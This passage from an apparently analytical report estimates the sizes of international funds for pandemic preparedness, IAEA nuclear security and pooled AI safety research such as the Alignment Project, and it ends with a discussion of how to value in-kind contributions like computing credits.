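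Tunisia's $870.9m is even harder to credit to the fund, because it is 35 times the size of the grant. A government might reorganise an existing health budget to win $25m, but it is unlikely to find another $871m for that purpose.

The fund can still increase spending on preparedness without increasing the total that banks lend. Suppose a government can borrow $100m and plans to spend all of it on roads. If a $25m grant for disease surveillance leads it to spend $50m of the loan on laboratories instead, spending on preparedness rises by $75m, though the bank lends no more than before. The fund's emphasis on joint planning by ministries, banks and UN agencies could produce useful shifts of this kind.

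The grants may also replace money that would have been spent anyway. If a ministry would have bought laboratory equipment without a grant, the grant frees its budget for something else, and preparedness gains less than the full amount. Donors, too, may have given the fund money that would otherwise have gone to the World Health Organization. The fund's effect could therefore be smaller than its $1.4bn in grants, and $11.5bn is too high to be a realistic maximum. If a tenth of the $10.1bn in outside money is new, the fund has brought in about $1bn beyond its grants; if half is new, it has brought in about $5bn.

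The fund's first round could supply the comparison group needed for a better estimate. It drew 179 proposals and funded 19, and reviewers had recommended some of those that went unfunded. If health lending and domestic spending on preparedness grew much faster after 2023 in the countries that won grants than in those that narrowly missed out, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much additional money the grants attracted.

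## How much does the IAEA Nuclear Security Fund spend, and how much of its money is tied?

The IAEA spent €33m from the Nuclear Security Fund in 2024, and about €132m in total from 2020 to 2024. At the end of 2024 it had a reserve of €67m, or roughly two years' spending, but it also had a list of projects it could not pay for. Donors had tied about 91% of what they gave that year to specific activities, and the agency could not move that money to the projects on the list.

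### Allotments and spending

The table uses the yearly allotments in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), which also gives spending as a percentage of each allotment. Spending for 2020 to 2023 is calculated by multiplying each year's allotment by that percentage. The 2024 spending amount is the IAEA's own figure.

| Year | Budget allotment | Spending as a share of allotment | Spending |
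|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | €94m | 16% | €15m |
| 2021 | €23m | 107% | €25m |
| 2022 | €20m | 135% | €27m |
| 2023 | €48m | 67% | €32m |
| 2024 | €28m | 116% | €33m |
| Total | €213m | 62% | €132m |

The largest allotment is almost five times the smallest. Spending varied much less and was very low only in 2020, when the pandemic forced the agency to hold fewer events in person. From 2021 spending rose every year, from about €25m to €33m, while allotments fell, more than doubled, and fell again.

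A reasonable figure for the fund's size in a recent year is €30m, close to the average for 2022 to 2024. A single year's allotment can be well above or below what the IAEA spends. The 2020 allotment was €94m, six times what the agency spent that year and nearly three times what it spent in its highest year. The 2022 allotment was €20m, about a quarter less than it spent that year.

Allotments vary a lot from year to year because the IAEA counts contributions when donors make them. If a donor gives €12m in 2020 for four years of training, the full €12m can enter the 2020 allotment even though the agency spends only €3m a year. The European Union's latest contribution similarly provides €7.2m for 2024 to 2027, or €1.8m a year. Single contributions to the fund have ranged from a few thousand euros to more than €11m, so one large agreement can change a year's allotment substantially. The 2020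 allotment probably included a lot of money for later years, since even €30m of spending would have used only a third of it.

The five-year average of the allotments is a better guide to annual spending, but it is still too high. It is €43m a year, compared with €26m of spending, a difference of €81m over the period. Some of that money was still unspent at the end of 2024. The agency may also have counted some of it twice, because it moved unspent money to postponed activities in 2023. It describes this money as left over from 2022, but it spent more than its allotment that year, so the money must have come from earlier allotments.

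Spending as a percentage of allotments depends on the size of the allotment as well as on how much work the IAEA does, though the agency presents a high percentage as a sign of efficiency. The rate was highest in 2022, at 135%, but the agency spent about €5m more in 2023, when the rate was 67%.

Although total spending was steady, the amounts spent on different kinds of work changed greatly. In 2024, spending on guidance more than doubled, and spending on education and training rose by over 60%. Spending on nuclear forensics, which traces the origin of seized material, rose by almost half, and spending on the security of radioactive sources rose by over 30%. Total spending rose by 11% at most, so the agency must have cut its spending on other work. One possible reason is that building and equipment costs fell after its new nuclear security training centre in Austria opened in October 2023.

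### The reserve and the balance

The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) gives audited figures for the fund.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balance at the start of the year | €104.0m | €106.8m |
| Revenue, including interest | €35.5m | €32.0m |
| Expenditure | €29.9m | €33.2m |
| Transfers out of the fund | €2.6m | €0.4m |
| Net losses, including exchange-rate losses | €0.3m | €0.1m |
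| Balance at the end of the year | €106.8m | €105.0m |

The 2024 expenditure matches the €33m in the Review. For 2023, the accounts show about €2m less spending than the Review's percentages imply. Counting that year's transfers as spending could explain the difference, but the Review may use a different accounting method. Using the audited figure for 2023 would lower the five-year total from €132m to about €130m.

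The two documents differ more on how much money was left over. The Review gives a reserve of €67m at the end of 2024, while the audited balance is €105.0m. The balance may include assets the agency cannot readily spend, such as equipment it has bought for countries but not yet delivered, or payments that donors still owe. The €67m is therefore the safer measure of money available for future work, although neither document explains the €38m difference.

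Most of the €67m reserve probably already has a purpose, rather than being held for emergencies. The IAEA said it was using the reserve for its 2025 programme, in line with approved work plans and its agreements with donors. At the 2024 rate of spending, about half would be left at the end of 2025 and would carry over into later years, as multi-year agreements allow. The reserve had been €68m a year earlier, so the agency was spending roughly what it took in and holding enough to cover about two years of spending.

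### How much of the money is tied?

The IAEA reports that in 2024 donors gave it €3.9m that it could spend on any part of its nuclear security programme, up from €2m in 2023.

This looser money made up 9% of all contributions to the fund in 2024. Dividing €3.9m by 0.09 gives total contributions of about €43m (€41m to €46m, allowing for rounding of the percentage), of which donors had earmarked about €39m. The same calculation for 2023, when the looser money's share was 8%, gives about €25m in contributions, including about €23m in earmarked money. The looser money almost doubled between the two years, but its share barely changed because earmarked contributions also grew quickly.

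These totals differ from the audited revenue, which was €32.0m in 2024 and €35.5m in 2023, but over the two years together contributions come to about €68m and revenue to €67.6m. Timing most likely explains the yearly differences. The IAEA does not record contributions with certain conditions as revenue until it has met those conditions. Across all its programmes, it held €69.3m of such money at the end of 2024, €13.1m more than a year earlier. Some 2024 contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund would then appear as revenue only in later accounts. The close match over two years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2023 estimate rests on two rounded numbers and the revenue includes interest.

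The fund's size in 2024 could be measured as €43m in contributions, €32m in revenue, €28m in allotments or €33m in spending. Only €3.9m of the contributions, one-eleventh, was money that the agency could direct within its nuclear security programme.

Some earmarks are much narrower than others, so leaving out all earmarked money would exclude too much. The EU's €7.2m covers training and similar support worldwide, help for Ukraine and a fellowship programme for women studying nuclear subjects, according to the EEAS. That leaves the agency considerable choice over how to spend it. By contrast, a grant listed by the Government of Canada pays for equipment and technical help at Ukrainian nuclear facilities, among other things.

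The Canadian grant can pay for nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and safeguards (checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons) as well as security. Some of the fund's spending therefore goes to purposes other than protection against theft and sabotage, though the total is unknown.

### How a fund with money can still run short

Suppose a fund holds €60m and plans €33m of work for the coming year. Donors have tied €30m to training courses and €24m to nuclear facilities in one country. The remaining €6m can pay for any nuclear security work.

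| Use the donors allow | Money held | Work planned | Result before using the untied €6m |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training courses | €30m | €14m | €16m left over |
| Facilities in one country | €24m | €10m | €14m left over |
| Radiation sources in hospitals | €0 | €9m | €9m short |
| Any nuclear security work | €6m | none assigned | €6m available |
| Total | €60m | €33m | |

The fund can put its untied €6m towards the hospital sources, but it is still €3m short. It ends the year with €30m in the bank and an unfunded project, so its appeal for more money is genuine despite the large balance.

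If a new donor gives €10m for training, the balance rises to €70m, but the hospital project is still €3m short. The shortfall would disappear without any new money if an existing donor let the fund spend €3m of its training contribution on the hospital. Growth in total contributions is therefore a poor sign of whether an agency can pay for its planned work.

The percentage of money that is tied is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show how well donors' conditions match the work that countries have asked for. In the example, donors have tied 90% of the fund. If they had instead tied all €60m, with €30m for training, €21m for the one country and €9m for hospitals, the fund could have paid for everything it had planned, because each contribution would have gone to work already in the plan.

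The real fund appears to have a similar mismatch. If its €67m reserve had the same mix as the contributions in 2024, only about €6m would be free of earmarks. The true amount is probably lower, because the agency can use unearmarked money wherever it runs short and is likely to spend it first. The IAEA had already presented every project on its January 2025 list to donors and was still waiting for the money. In March 2026, according to the EEAS, the EU told the agency's board that parts of the programme were still significantly short of money and called on other donors to give more.

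The agency partly gets around narrow earmarks by paying for an event from more than one source. In 2024, it funded 49% of its nuclear security events this way, up from 31% in 2023. This helps only if the purposes of the contributions overlap.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists €159.4m of "unfunded" operational work for 2026. This figure covers every subject the agency works on, from cancer treatment to nuclear power, so it is not the Nuclear Security Fund's shortfall. "Unfunded" means only that the regular budget does not cover the work, and voluntary donors may pay for much of it.

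### Nuclear security money outside the fund

The fund's accounts leave out the nuclear security work that the agency pays for from its regular budget. All 180 member states must pay into that budget, whereas only 25 gave to the fund between 2020 and 2024.

The IAEA's main budget figures combine nuclear security with nuclear safety. The agency reports spending €39.9m from its regular budget on the two in 2024. The audited total is higher, at €47.1m, because it includes costs such as the depreciation of buildings and equipment. The 2026 regular budget has €42.8m for safety and security.

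Security's share of those sums can be estimated only roughly. It is one of five programmes under the combined heading, so an equal split would give it €8m to €9m in 2024. Adding the €33.2m from the fund gives a total of €41m to €43m for nuclear security. The programmes may differ in size, but even if the regular budget had spent nothing on safety, the two sources together could not have provided more than about €80m. The fund was very probably the larger source, since the regular budget could have matched it only if security took at least 70% of the combined money.

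The IAEA also pays for safety and security work from other funds. In 2024 it spent €138.4m on the two subjects from all sources, more than four times what it spent from the Nuclear Security Fund. Using the €138.4m as the agency's nuclear security budget would overstate that budget, because the figure includes a great deal of work on preventing accidents.

The regular budget is steadier than the fund, but its 2026 total is the same as in 2025, with no adjustment for inflation, so it will buy somewhat less. Countries also pay late. At the end of 2024 they owed €48.8m in regular contributions, equal to 11.5% of the amount due for that year. By the time of the 2025 accounts, the unpaid total had risen to €124.2m, nearly a third of the year's contributions, as the EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee. The agency still used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, so the arrears had not yet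 led to a similar fall in spending.

Governments spend far more on related work through their own programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists $2,367m for the American Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account in the 2026 fiscal year. That is roughly 65 times what the Nuclear Security Fund spent in 2024, which was about $36m at that year's exchange rate.

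That account covers much more than the fund does. It pays for six programmes against weapons of mass destruction, whose work ranges from assessing other countries' weapons programmes to improving security at civil nuclear sites, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2025). Even if only a tenth of the account paid for work similar to the fund's, that tenth would be more than six times what the IAEA spent from the fund.

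Some countries also run nuclear security projects directly with other governments, without going through the IAEA. Each state is responsible for security within its own borders, so governments and plant operators pay for most of the guards, fences and alarms at their own nuclear sites. The fund's accounts don't include this domestic spending.

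## How much money have states pooled for AI safety?

Governments have put at most about £21m ($29m) into the Alignment Project, the clearest case of several states paying jointly for AI safety. The project had raised over £27m by February 2026, of which £5.6m came from OpenAI. Nine other private organisations back it, and most of their contributions are unpublished, so the governments' share could be far below £21m. The upper limit rises to about £31m if it includes the money three governments promised in 2024 for research on AI-generated content.

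### Who backs the Alignment Project

The project opened on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Government of Canada (2025) put the figure at £15.9m (C$29m) the same day. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12m and six new partners, bringing the total to £27m. It also named the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and researchers at Stanford testing a training method with more predictable results.

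Even at launch, the Alignment Project was large for this field, with about $20m. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12m to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

| Kind of backer | Backers at launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | |
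| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The table lists 16 names but probably fewer separate contributions. The six names in the first two rows represent only three countries. CIFAR is a charity that distributes the Canadian institute's research money, so the two count as one contribution. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant and may be listed for that work rather than for giving money of its own.

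Some backers also provide support other than grants. AWS offers computing credits, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing too. Private investors can buy shares in companies working on alignment. Unlike grant-makers, they hope to get their money back with a profit. It is unclear whether the £27m includes any such investments.

### How much of the £27m came from governments?

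Only two backers have published a cash figure. OpenAI promised $7.5m (about £5.6m) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and Canada promised up to C$1m (about £0.55m). Together, these pledges make up less than a quarter of the total. Neither the UK institute nor the UK government gave an amount for Britain or Australia when they announced the money.

The governments' share therefore has to be worked out by subtraction. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6m from £27m leaves £21.4m. The governments gave that much only if Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the other private backers gave nothing. If those backers gave half of the £21.4m, the governments gave £10.7m.

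The February announcement sets a tighter limit on Australia's contribution, which is likely to be a few million pounds at most. The new money came to £12m, and OpenAI supplied £5.6m of it, so all the other new partners together gave no more than £6.4m. Microsoft promised some of that.

The £27m may or may not include AWS's offer of up to £5m in computing credits, which let researchers use the company's computers for free. If it includes the full £5m, the most that governments can have given falls to £16.4m.

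The AWS credits were probably additional to the £15.9m, though the evidence is mixed. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described a fund of over £15m and listed the credits as something it would provide "in addition". The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), gave £15m as the amount available for research proposals and mentioned a "substantial compute budget" elsewhere. This guidance is the most direct account of how the institute planned to use the money. But the Government of Canada named AWS among the organisations behind the £15.9m, and the credits were the only contribution AWS described at the launch, so the £16.4m is still worth keeping as a second case.

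### What Canada's C$1m pays for

The Canadian government announced that it would contribute C$1m "to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project". Davidson described this as up to C$1m for Canadian research, with CIFAR handling the money, so it does not appear to be a payment to Britain.

CIFAR had awarded C$660,000 by February 2026. Brooks reports that each of the four Canadian projects will receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Extending all four would bring the cost to C$1.32m, more than the C$1m Canada promised. The remaining C$340,000 is enough to extend two. CIFAR may expect to extend only some projects, or it may have to find more money. It may also be using part of the C$1m for the computing and expert support that come with the grants.

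Each Canadian grant is worth about £90,000 for the first year. If the £27m went to 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, five times as much. The Canadian projects also get support from the international programme, including computing and advice. One of them, led by a statistician at the University of Alberta, aims to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect.

Canada's contribution is earmarked more tightly than most of the IAEA examples. Its C$1m stays with Canadian researchers, whereas a donor that earmarks money for nuclear security training abroad gives that money up. Excluding Canada's contribution lowers the total by about £0.5m at most.

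### One selection process, several payers

The Alignment Project seems to have no common account like the one the World Bank holds for the Pandemic Fund. Its backers share a process for choosing projects, but at least some appear to pay for them separately.

A researcher first applied through a British government website. If the proposal made the shortlist, a member of the UK institute's staff helped improve it. A separate panel then assessed the full application, and a selection board decided whether to fund it. The successful applicant's university signed an agreement with what the institute called "the funder(s)" and would receive the money directly.

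The rules also varied by funder. Some funders would support companies, and some could add their own scoring to the common criteria. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for projects in general. The shorter period may reflect the British financial year, which ends in March, a few months after the institute originally planned to choose the projects.

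The project counts as pooling in the loose sense that several governments support one joint programme. It may not count if pooling requires a common account. Under that stricter definition, the confirmed total of state-pooled AI safety money could be zero, even though the grants are real and the governments coordinated them.

OpenAI's grant looks more like a contribution to a common fund than Canada's does. The company said its money would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. Canada, by contrast, chose in advance which country's researchers could benefit.

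Under a strict test, the IAEA's most tightly earmarked money might not count either. But the IAEA receives that money and records it in its accounts. The Alignment Project has no published accounts showing each backer's payments, so its total is harder to check.

### From money "available" to money "awarded"

The UK government described £27m as "available" in February 2026, and by August the UK AI Security Institute described the same money as "awarded" in the first round. If the later wording is right, the project had committed all its money to grantees.

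This is plausible because an average grant of £450,000 falls well within the first round's range of £50,000 to £1m. OpenAI also said that its grant would increase the number of projects funded "in the current round". The February wording could have meant that the institute was announcing the awards and their funding together.

But "awarded" may be imprecise, because backers had provided the money for several purposes. If £5m of the total was computing credits, the 60 projects received £22m in other support, an average of about £367,000 each. Some of the money may also have gone to companies as investments.

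Funders have probably paid out much less than £27m so far. According to the guidance for applicants, they normally pay monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress. The grantee therefore spends the money before the funder disburses it, which reverses the usual order. For example, a university might pay a researcher in March and receive the grant money for that month in April.

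If all 60 projects began in March 2026, lasted 18 months and cost the same amount each month, the funders would have made six of 18 monthly payments by the end of September, or £9m. The total would be £13.5m if the projects lasted 12 months and just under £7m if they lasted 24. These amounts are only illustrations. Some projects may have started earlier, because the UK AI Security Institute originally planned to notify applicants in November 2025. Others may have started late while universities recruited staff.

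The project's £27m is closer to the Pandemic Fund's awards and should not be compared with the fund's transfers or the IAEA's expenditure.

### What happened to the second round

When it announced the 60 awards, the UK government said a second round would open in summer 2026. In March the UK AI Security Institute still expected to reopen applications that summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, however, it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer more academic grants.

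The institute did not explain the change. The simplest explanation is that the first round used all the money and the backers had not promised enough for another, which would fit the claim that the project had awarded £27m. But the institute could also have changed its research priorities or lacked the staff to manage a second round alongside 60 new projects.

There is little sign of a replacement among its other programmes. The institute had run three large grant programmes, including the Alignment Project, and none was accepting applications, according to text from its grants page that the grant-listing website Granted AI reproduced in May 2026.

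A new academic grant programme would add to the pooled total only if several governments paid for it, wherever its grantees were. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes an earlier Challenge Fund that offered researchers around the world up to £200,000 per project. The institute ran it as a British programme, so if an Australian university won a grant, Britain would be paying for research in Australia, but Australia would not have put any money into the fund.

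The £27m is therefore the result of one fundraising effort and one round of grants. Averaged over the time from the launch to early October 2026, it comes to about £23m a year, but that average suggests a steady income, which the project has not shown. A second round of the same size would double the total, and the yearly average will keep falling if there are no further rounds.

### The $11m for research on AI-generated content

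In November 2024, governments announced another possible source of pooled money at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose initial members were nine countries and the European Union. The network's research agenda covered synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which can include material used for fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

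In a 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported more than $11m in commitments from governments and private funders. The individual amounts add up to that figure only if it includes one year of the Korean and Australian money.

| Funder | What it promised | Amount in the $11m |
|---|---|---:|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8m in one fiscal year | $3.80m |
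| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years | $1.80m |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | A$2.2m a year | $1.42m |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | $3.00m |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1m | $1.00m |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | $0.25m |
| Total | | $11.27m |

Governments account for $7.0m of the $11.3m. Counting all four years of South Korea's pledge raises the governments' share to $12.4m and the total to $16.7m. Australia gave no end date for its funding, and each further year would add $1.42m.

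These were promises, and some or all of the $3.8m from the United States may never have been paid. That money was for the 2025 fiscal year, but the US government shut down USAID as a separate aid agency in July 2025, three months before the fiscal year ended. Australia and South Korea promised yearly payments from domestic programmes, which were less exposed to that decision, but their announcements are not evidence that they paid.

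The American money also had a broader purpose than the headline suggested. USAID planned to support the development and use of safe AI in its partner countries, partly through research on synthetic content. If a quarter of the $3.8m went to that research, for example, the American contribution to the research agenda was just under $1m.

The three governments did not plan to put their money into a common fund. South Korea would pay for research through its own AI safety institute, and Australia through its national science agency. They did share a list of research priorities. According to the Government of Canada's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, the supporting governments would use the list as a reference when planning their work. This arrangement is weaker than the Alignment Project's shared process for choosing grantees.

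Not all of the research clearly aims to make AI systems safe. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) includes building safeguards into models, which fits the definition well. It also includes studying how AI-generated content affects society, which could help governments reduce harm but does not change the systems themselves.

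For these reasons the governments' $12.4m belongs only in a generous estimate.

The network also organised a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model made by Meta. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which covered general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. Each institute contributed staff time in kind, but NIST gave no budget figure for the work.

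### An international report with one main payer

The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence on what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they may be. More than 100 independent experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations have nominated members to its advisory panel. Its known funding comes from Britain, though it looks like a strong candidate for pooled funding.

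The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists 13 secretariat staff, eight at the British institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A procurement notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirms that the department has a contract with Mila to deliver the 2025/2026 report, so the Mila staff are not in themselves evidence of Canadian government funding.

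The report would add little to the total even if it counted. If all 13 people in the secretariat worked on it full time, at an assumed cost of £100,000 each a year, the secretariat would cost £1.3m a year. This excludes the time of the experts and panel members. Other governments help by nominating people to the panel, which is not a financial contribution.

Early in 2025 the UK government said it would continue to provide the report's secretariat until there was agreement on a suitable long-term international home. If a new host collected contributions from several states, that money could count as pooled. For now, the report is an international effort, but one government pays most or all of its known costs.

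### The United Nations and the European Union

The UN's scientific panel on AI has wider political support than either the Alignment Project or the safety report. The General Assembly set it up by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Its 40 expert members serve for three years without pay, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*.

Any UN money for the panel's meetings or staff would probably pass the pooling test, since member states fund the UN together. The test of purpose is harder to pass, because the panel's job is to assess how AI is transforming people's lives, which covers much more than safety. The experts might spend much of their time on other subjects, so a UN budget for the panel would not show how much states were paying to make AI systems safe.

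The UN Secretary-General has also proposed a voluntary fund to help countries develop their ability to use AI. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a structure much like the Pandemic Fund's. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core money, an administrator would manage it, and a committee including donors and beneficiaries would guide decisions. Technical panels would assess proposed investments.

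The proposed fund does not exist yet, so it adds nothing to the total. If states set it up as proposed, it would be more clearly pooled than the Alignment Project. But training officials or buying computers for a country without them does not in itself make AI systems safe. A grant to help a country test dangerous AI systems could count as safety spending, but a grant to help farmers use AI would not.

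EU research spending is hard to classify. The EU budget contains money from 27 countries, so any AI safety grant from it is literally pooled. However, the EU acts as a single donor when it gives to CEPI or the IAEA. It would be inconsistent to count the EU's own research programmes as pooled but its gift to CEPI as one donor's contribution.

The totals below treat the EU as one donor, so they exclude research that it funds alone. Using the literal definition instead would add EU grants whose stated purpose is AI safety to the AI total. It would also add EU research on epidemics and nuclear security to the catastrophic risk total, and that addition could be much larger.

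### Why national institutes do not count

The UK AI Security Institute has a larger budget than the Alignment Project, the international project it leads. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66m in the 2025/26 financial year and £60m in each of the following four years. The Alignment Project has £27m in total, less than half of the institute's planned budget for any one of those years.

These are planned budgets. DSIT warned that it could move money between years or programmes and that the final figures might differ. It based the institute's allocation on maintaining current operations, so the £240m is not new money to expand international research.

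The institute's ordinary budget does not count as pooled money because one government provides it and decides how to use it. This is true even though British tests of an AI model may help people in other countries and foreign researchers may win British grants. The same rule excludes the £59m AI safety programme run by ARIA, another British public body. Transformer noted that this programme was much larger than the Alignment Project at its launch.

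Adding the institute's budget to the Alignment Project's £27m could also count some money twice, because the institute funds some of the project's grants directly and may pay for them from its £66m or £60m allocation.

This count can include one project and exclude a similar one. Brooks reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme at CIFAR had 16 research projects after the four alignment grants joined it. Those four count here only because Canada made them part of an international programme. The other 12 may be just as useful and study similar problems, but they don't count because Canada supports them only through its national programme.

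The AI total excludes national budgets. Including them would make it several times larger, but a fair comparison would then also have to include national spending on epidemics and nuclear security. The American nuclear nonproliferation account alone is about 30 times the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget of roughly $80m, so including national budgets would not necessarily narrow the gap.

### Low, middle and high totals

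The three totals below start from the Alignment Project's published £27m and exclude OpenAI's contribution. The low total also assumes that the £27m includes the full £5m of AWS credits, and it leaves out Canada's C$1m because that money is only for Canadian research. The high total adds the American, Australian and South Korean promises for research on AI-generated content, counting all four years of South Korea's money and one year of Australia's.

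| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment Project | £27.0m | £27.0m | £27.0m |
| Less OpenAI's contribution | −£5.6m | −£5.6m | −£5.6m |
| Less AWS computing credits | −£5.0m | | |
| Less Canada's contribution | −£0.5m | | |
| Plus three governments' promises from 2024 | | | £9.3m |
| Total | £15.9m | £21.4m | £30.7m |
| Approximate dollar value | $21m | $29m | $41m |

The dollar values use the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant, about $1.34 to the pound. The low total would be £16.4m if it included Canada's money. The institute describes its funding as "over" £27m, so each total could be several hundred thousand pounds too low.

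Even the low total may be more than governments gave, and this error could be much larger than the one in the other direction. The total still includes any cash from Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the other private backers whose amounts are unknown. If private backers supplied half of what remains after the subtractions, the governments' part of the low total would be about £8m. Canada is the only government with a published contribution, so there is no good way to set a minimum for all three governments.

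The middle total is the best upper limit for state money in the Alignment Project. It excludes the one large private contribution with a known value and does not assume that the £27m included the computing credits. The high total is useful mainly for checking whether a looser definition would change the comparison. It combines money the UK institute says the project has awarded with promises that governments may not have kept.

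A comparison that includes private donors on both sides would start with the full £27m (about $36m). If the AWS credits were additional to that sum and researchers could use all of them, the project's total support would be £32m (about $43m).

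## How should contributions in kind be counted?

The fairest way to count gifts in kind is to list them beside the cash total without adding them to it. The same gift can reasonably be valued at several amounts, the largest four times the smallest, and public bodies often leave donated work out of their accounts. For the Alignment Project, the choice affects up to £5m of computing credits, which may be either within the published total of £27m or on top of it.

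### Why this matters more for AI safety

CEPI's investor table and the Pandemic Fund's accounts record money. AI researchers also need large amounts of computing, which the companies that own the computers can give them directly. The UK AI Security Institute offers its grantees grants, cloud computing, free use of companies' AI models over the internet ("API credits") and advice from its researchers. When the project opened, the UK government invited new partners to contribute grants, computing or investment in start-ups, so a partner could join without giving researchers any cash.

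Amazon's AWS credits are worth £5m at list price, equal to 19% of the £27m. The IAEA's 2024 accounts record €10.2m in gifts in kind for the whole agency, equal to 4% of the €248.4m it received in voluntary cash.

### Four values for one gift

The list price is what a customer without a discount would pay. It is easy to find, but large customers often pay less, and the company sets the price itself.

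The cost to the giver is usually lower and harder to establish. If a company lends computers that would otherwise stand idle, it pays for little more than the electricity. If a customer would have rented them, the company also loses that income.

The third value is what the recipient would have paid for a substitute. A research group might have rented similar computers from a cheaper company, or managed with fewer of them.

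The last measure is the value of what the recipient actually used. "Up to £5m" is a ceiling, and researchers may not need all of it. The IAEA similarly discounts equipment in transit to the countries it helps. It counts the equipment at half its value after more than 12 months and at zero after more than 24 months, because the equipment may never arrive or may be obsolete when it does.

The table applies these values to the AWS offer. Only the £5m is a real figure. The others are illustrative and assume that researchers use 60% of the credits, that supplying the computing costs AWS 40% of the list price, and that another company would have sold the same computing for 30% less than AWS charges.

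| What is being valued | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| The whole offer at list price | £5m | £5.0m |
| The credits used, at list price | 60% of £5m | £3.0m |
| A substitute for the credits used | 70% of £3m | £2.1m |
| The cost to AWS of the credits used | 40% of £3m | £1.2m |

If the credits are additional to the £27m, the project's total support is £32.0m using the first value and £28.2m using the last. The two values differ by a factor of four, but the totals differ by only 13% because the credits are a small share of the support.

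The £2.1m may still overstate what the credits are worth to researchers. Suppose that, if they had to pay, they would have bought only half as much computing, for £1.05m. The other half is still useful to them, but worth less than its price. The credits are then worth between £1.05m and £2.1m to the researchers, and £1.2m in cash might have helped them more.

Which value to use depends on the question. The cost to the donor best measures how much the donor has given up, while the substitute price best measures how much the gift has added to research. The list price of the whole offer is comparable only with a pledge, because nobody has used any of it yet.

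### Removing a gift from a total

The AWS credits are private, so they don't belong in a total for state money. If the £27m includes them, the amount to subtract is the value at which they were counted.

Suppose the UK government included the AWS credits in its total at their full list price of £5m. Subtracting that and OpenAI's £5.6m leaves at most £16.4m from governments. If an analyst estimated that the credits cost AWS only £1.2m and subtracted that instead, the result would be £20.2m, which would wrongly count the other £3.8m of the AWS gift as government money. The lower valuation is reasonable for judging the company's generosity, but not for working out how much governments gave.

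The same applies to a total that includes private donors. If the £27m includes the credits, someone who prefers the £1.2m valuation should replace the £5m with £1.2m, which gives £23.2m. Adding £1.2m to the £27m would count the credits twice.

### What the accounting rules require

Many governments and international organisations follow the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS). A new revenue standard, IPSAS 47, replaces IPSAS 23 and two others from January 2026, according to FM magazine's *IPSASB updates revenue transaction and transfer expense standards* (2023). IPSAS 23 put gifts in kind in the same broad class as cash gifts. XRB's *PBE IPSAS 23*, New Zealand's version, lists goods and services in kind among "transfers", along with grants, donations and bequests.

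IPSAS 47 lets public bodies choose whether to record donated services as revenue, according to *Introduction to IPSASs 'Revenues'* (2024), a training module hosted by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). The standard strongly encourages bodies to describe these services in their accounts, especially if they depend on the services to operate. The module's examples include volunteer firefighters, parents who help in schools and technical assistance from other governments.

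A body may leave donated services out of its accounts because it does not control them, since a volunteer can usually stop coming, or because it cannot price them reliably. If it does record a service, it normally enters the same amount as revenue and as an expense, because it uses up the service as it receives it. Recording £1m of donated work therefore adds £1m to both income and spending but gives the body no more money to spend.

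The rules on payment in goods or other assets are firmer. A body that receives such a payment under a binding agreement measures it at current value. IFAC also warns against presuming that a list price is the true value of a good or service. That warning is about dividing a payment between the tasks in an agreement, not about gifts, but the same caution makes sense for computing credits.

The standard treats a loan at below-market interest as partly a gift. In one of IFAC's examples, a health authority borrows 5m over five years at 5% interest when the market rate is 10%. If it repays the loan in equal yearly instalments, the payments are worth about 4.4m when discounted at the market rate, so the gift is about 0.6m. By the same reasoning, a company that sold computing to safety researchers at half price would be making them a partial gift.

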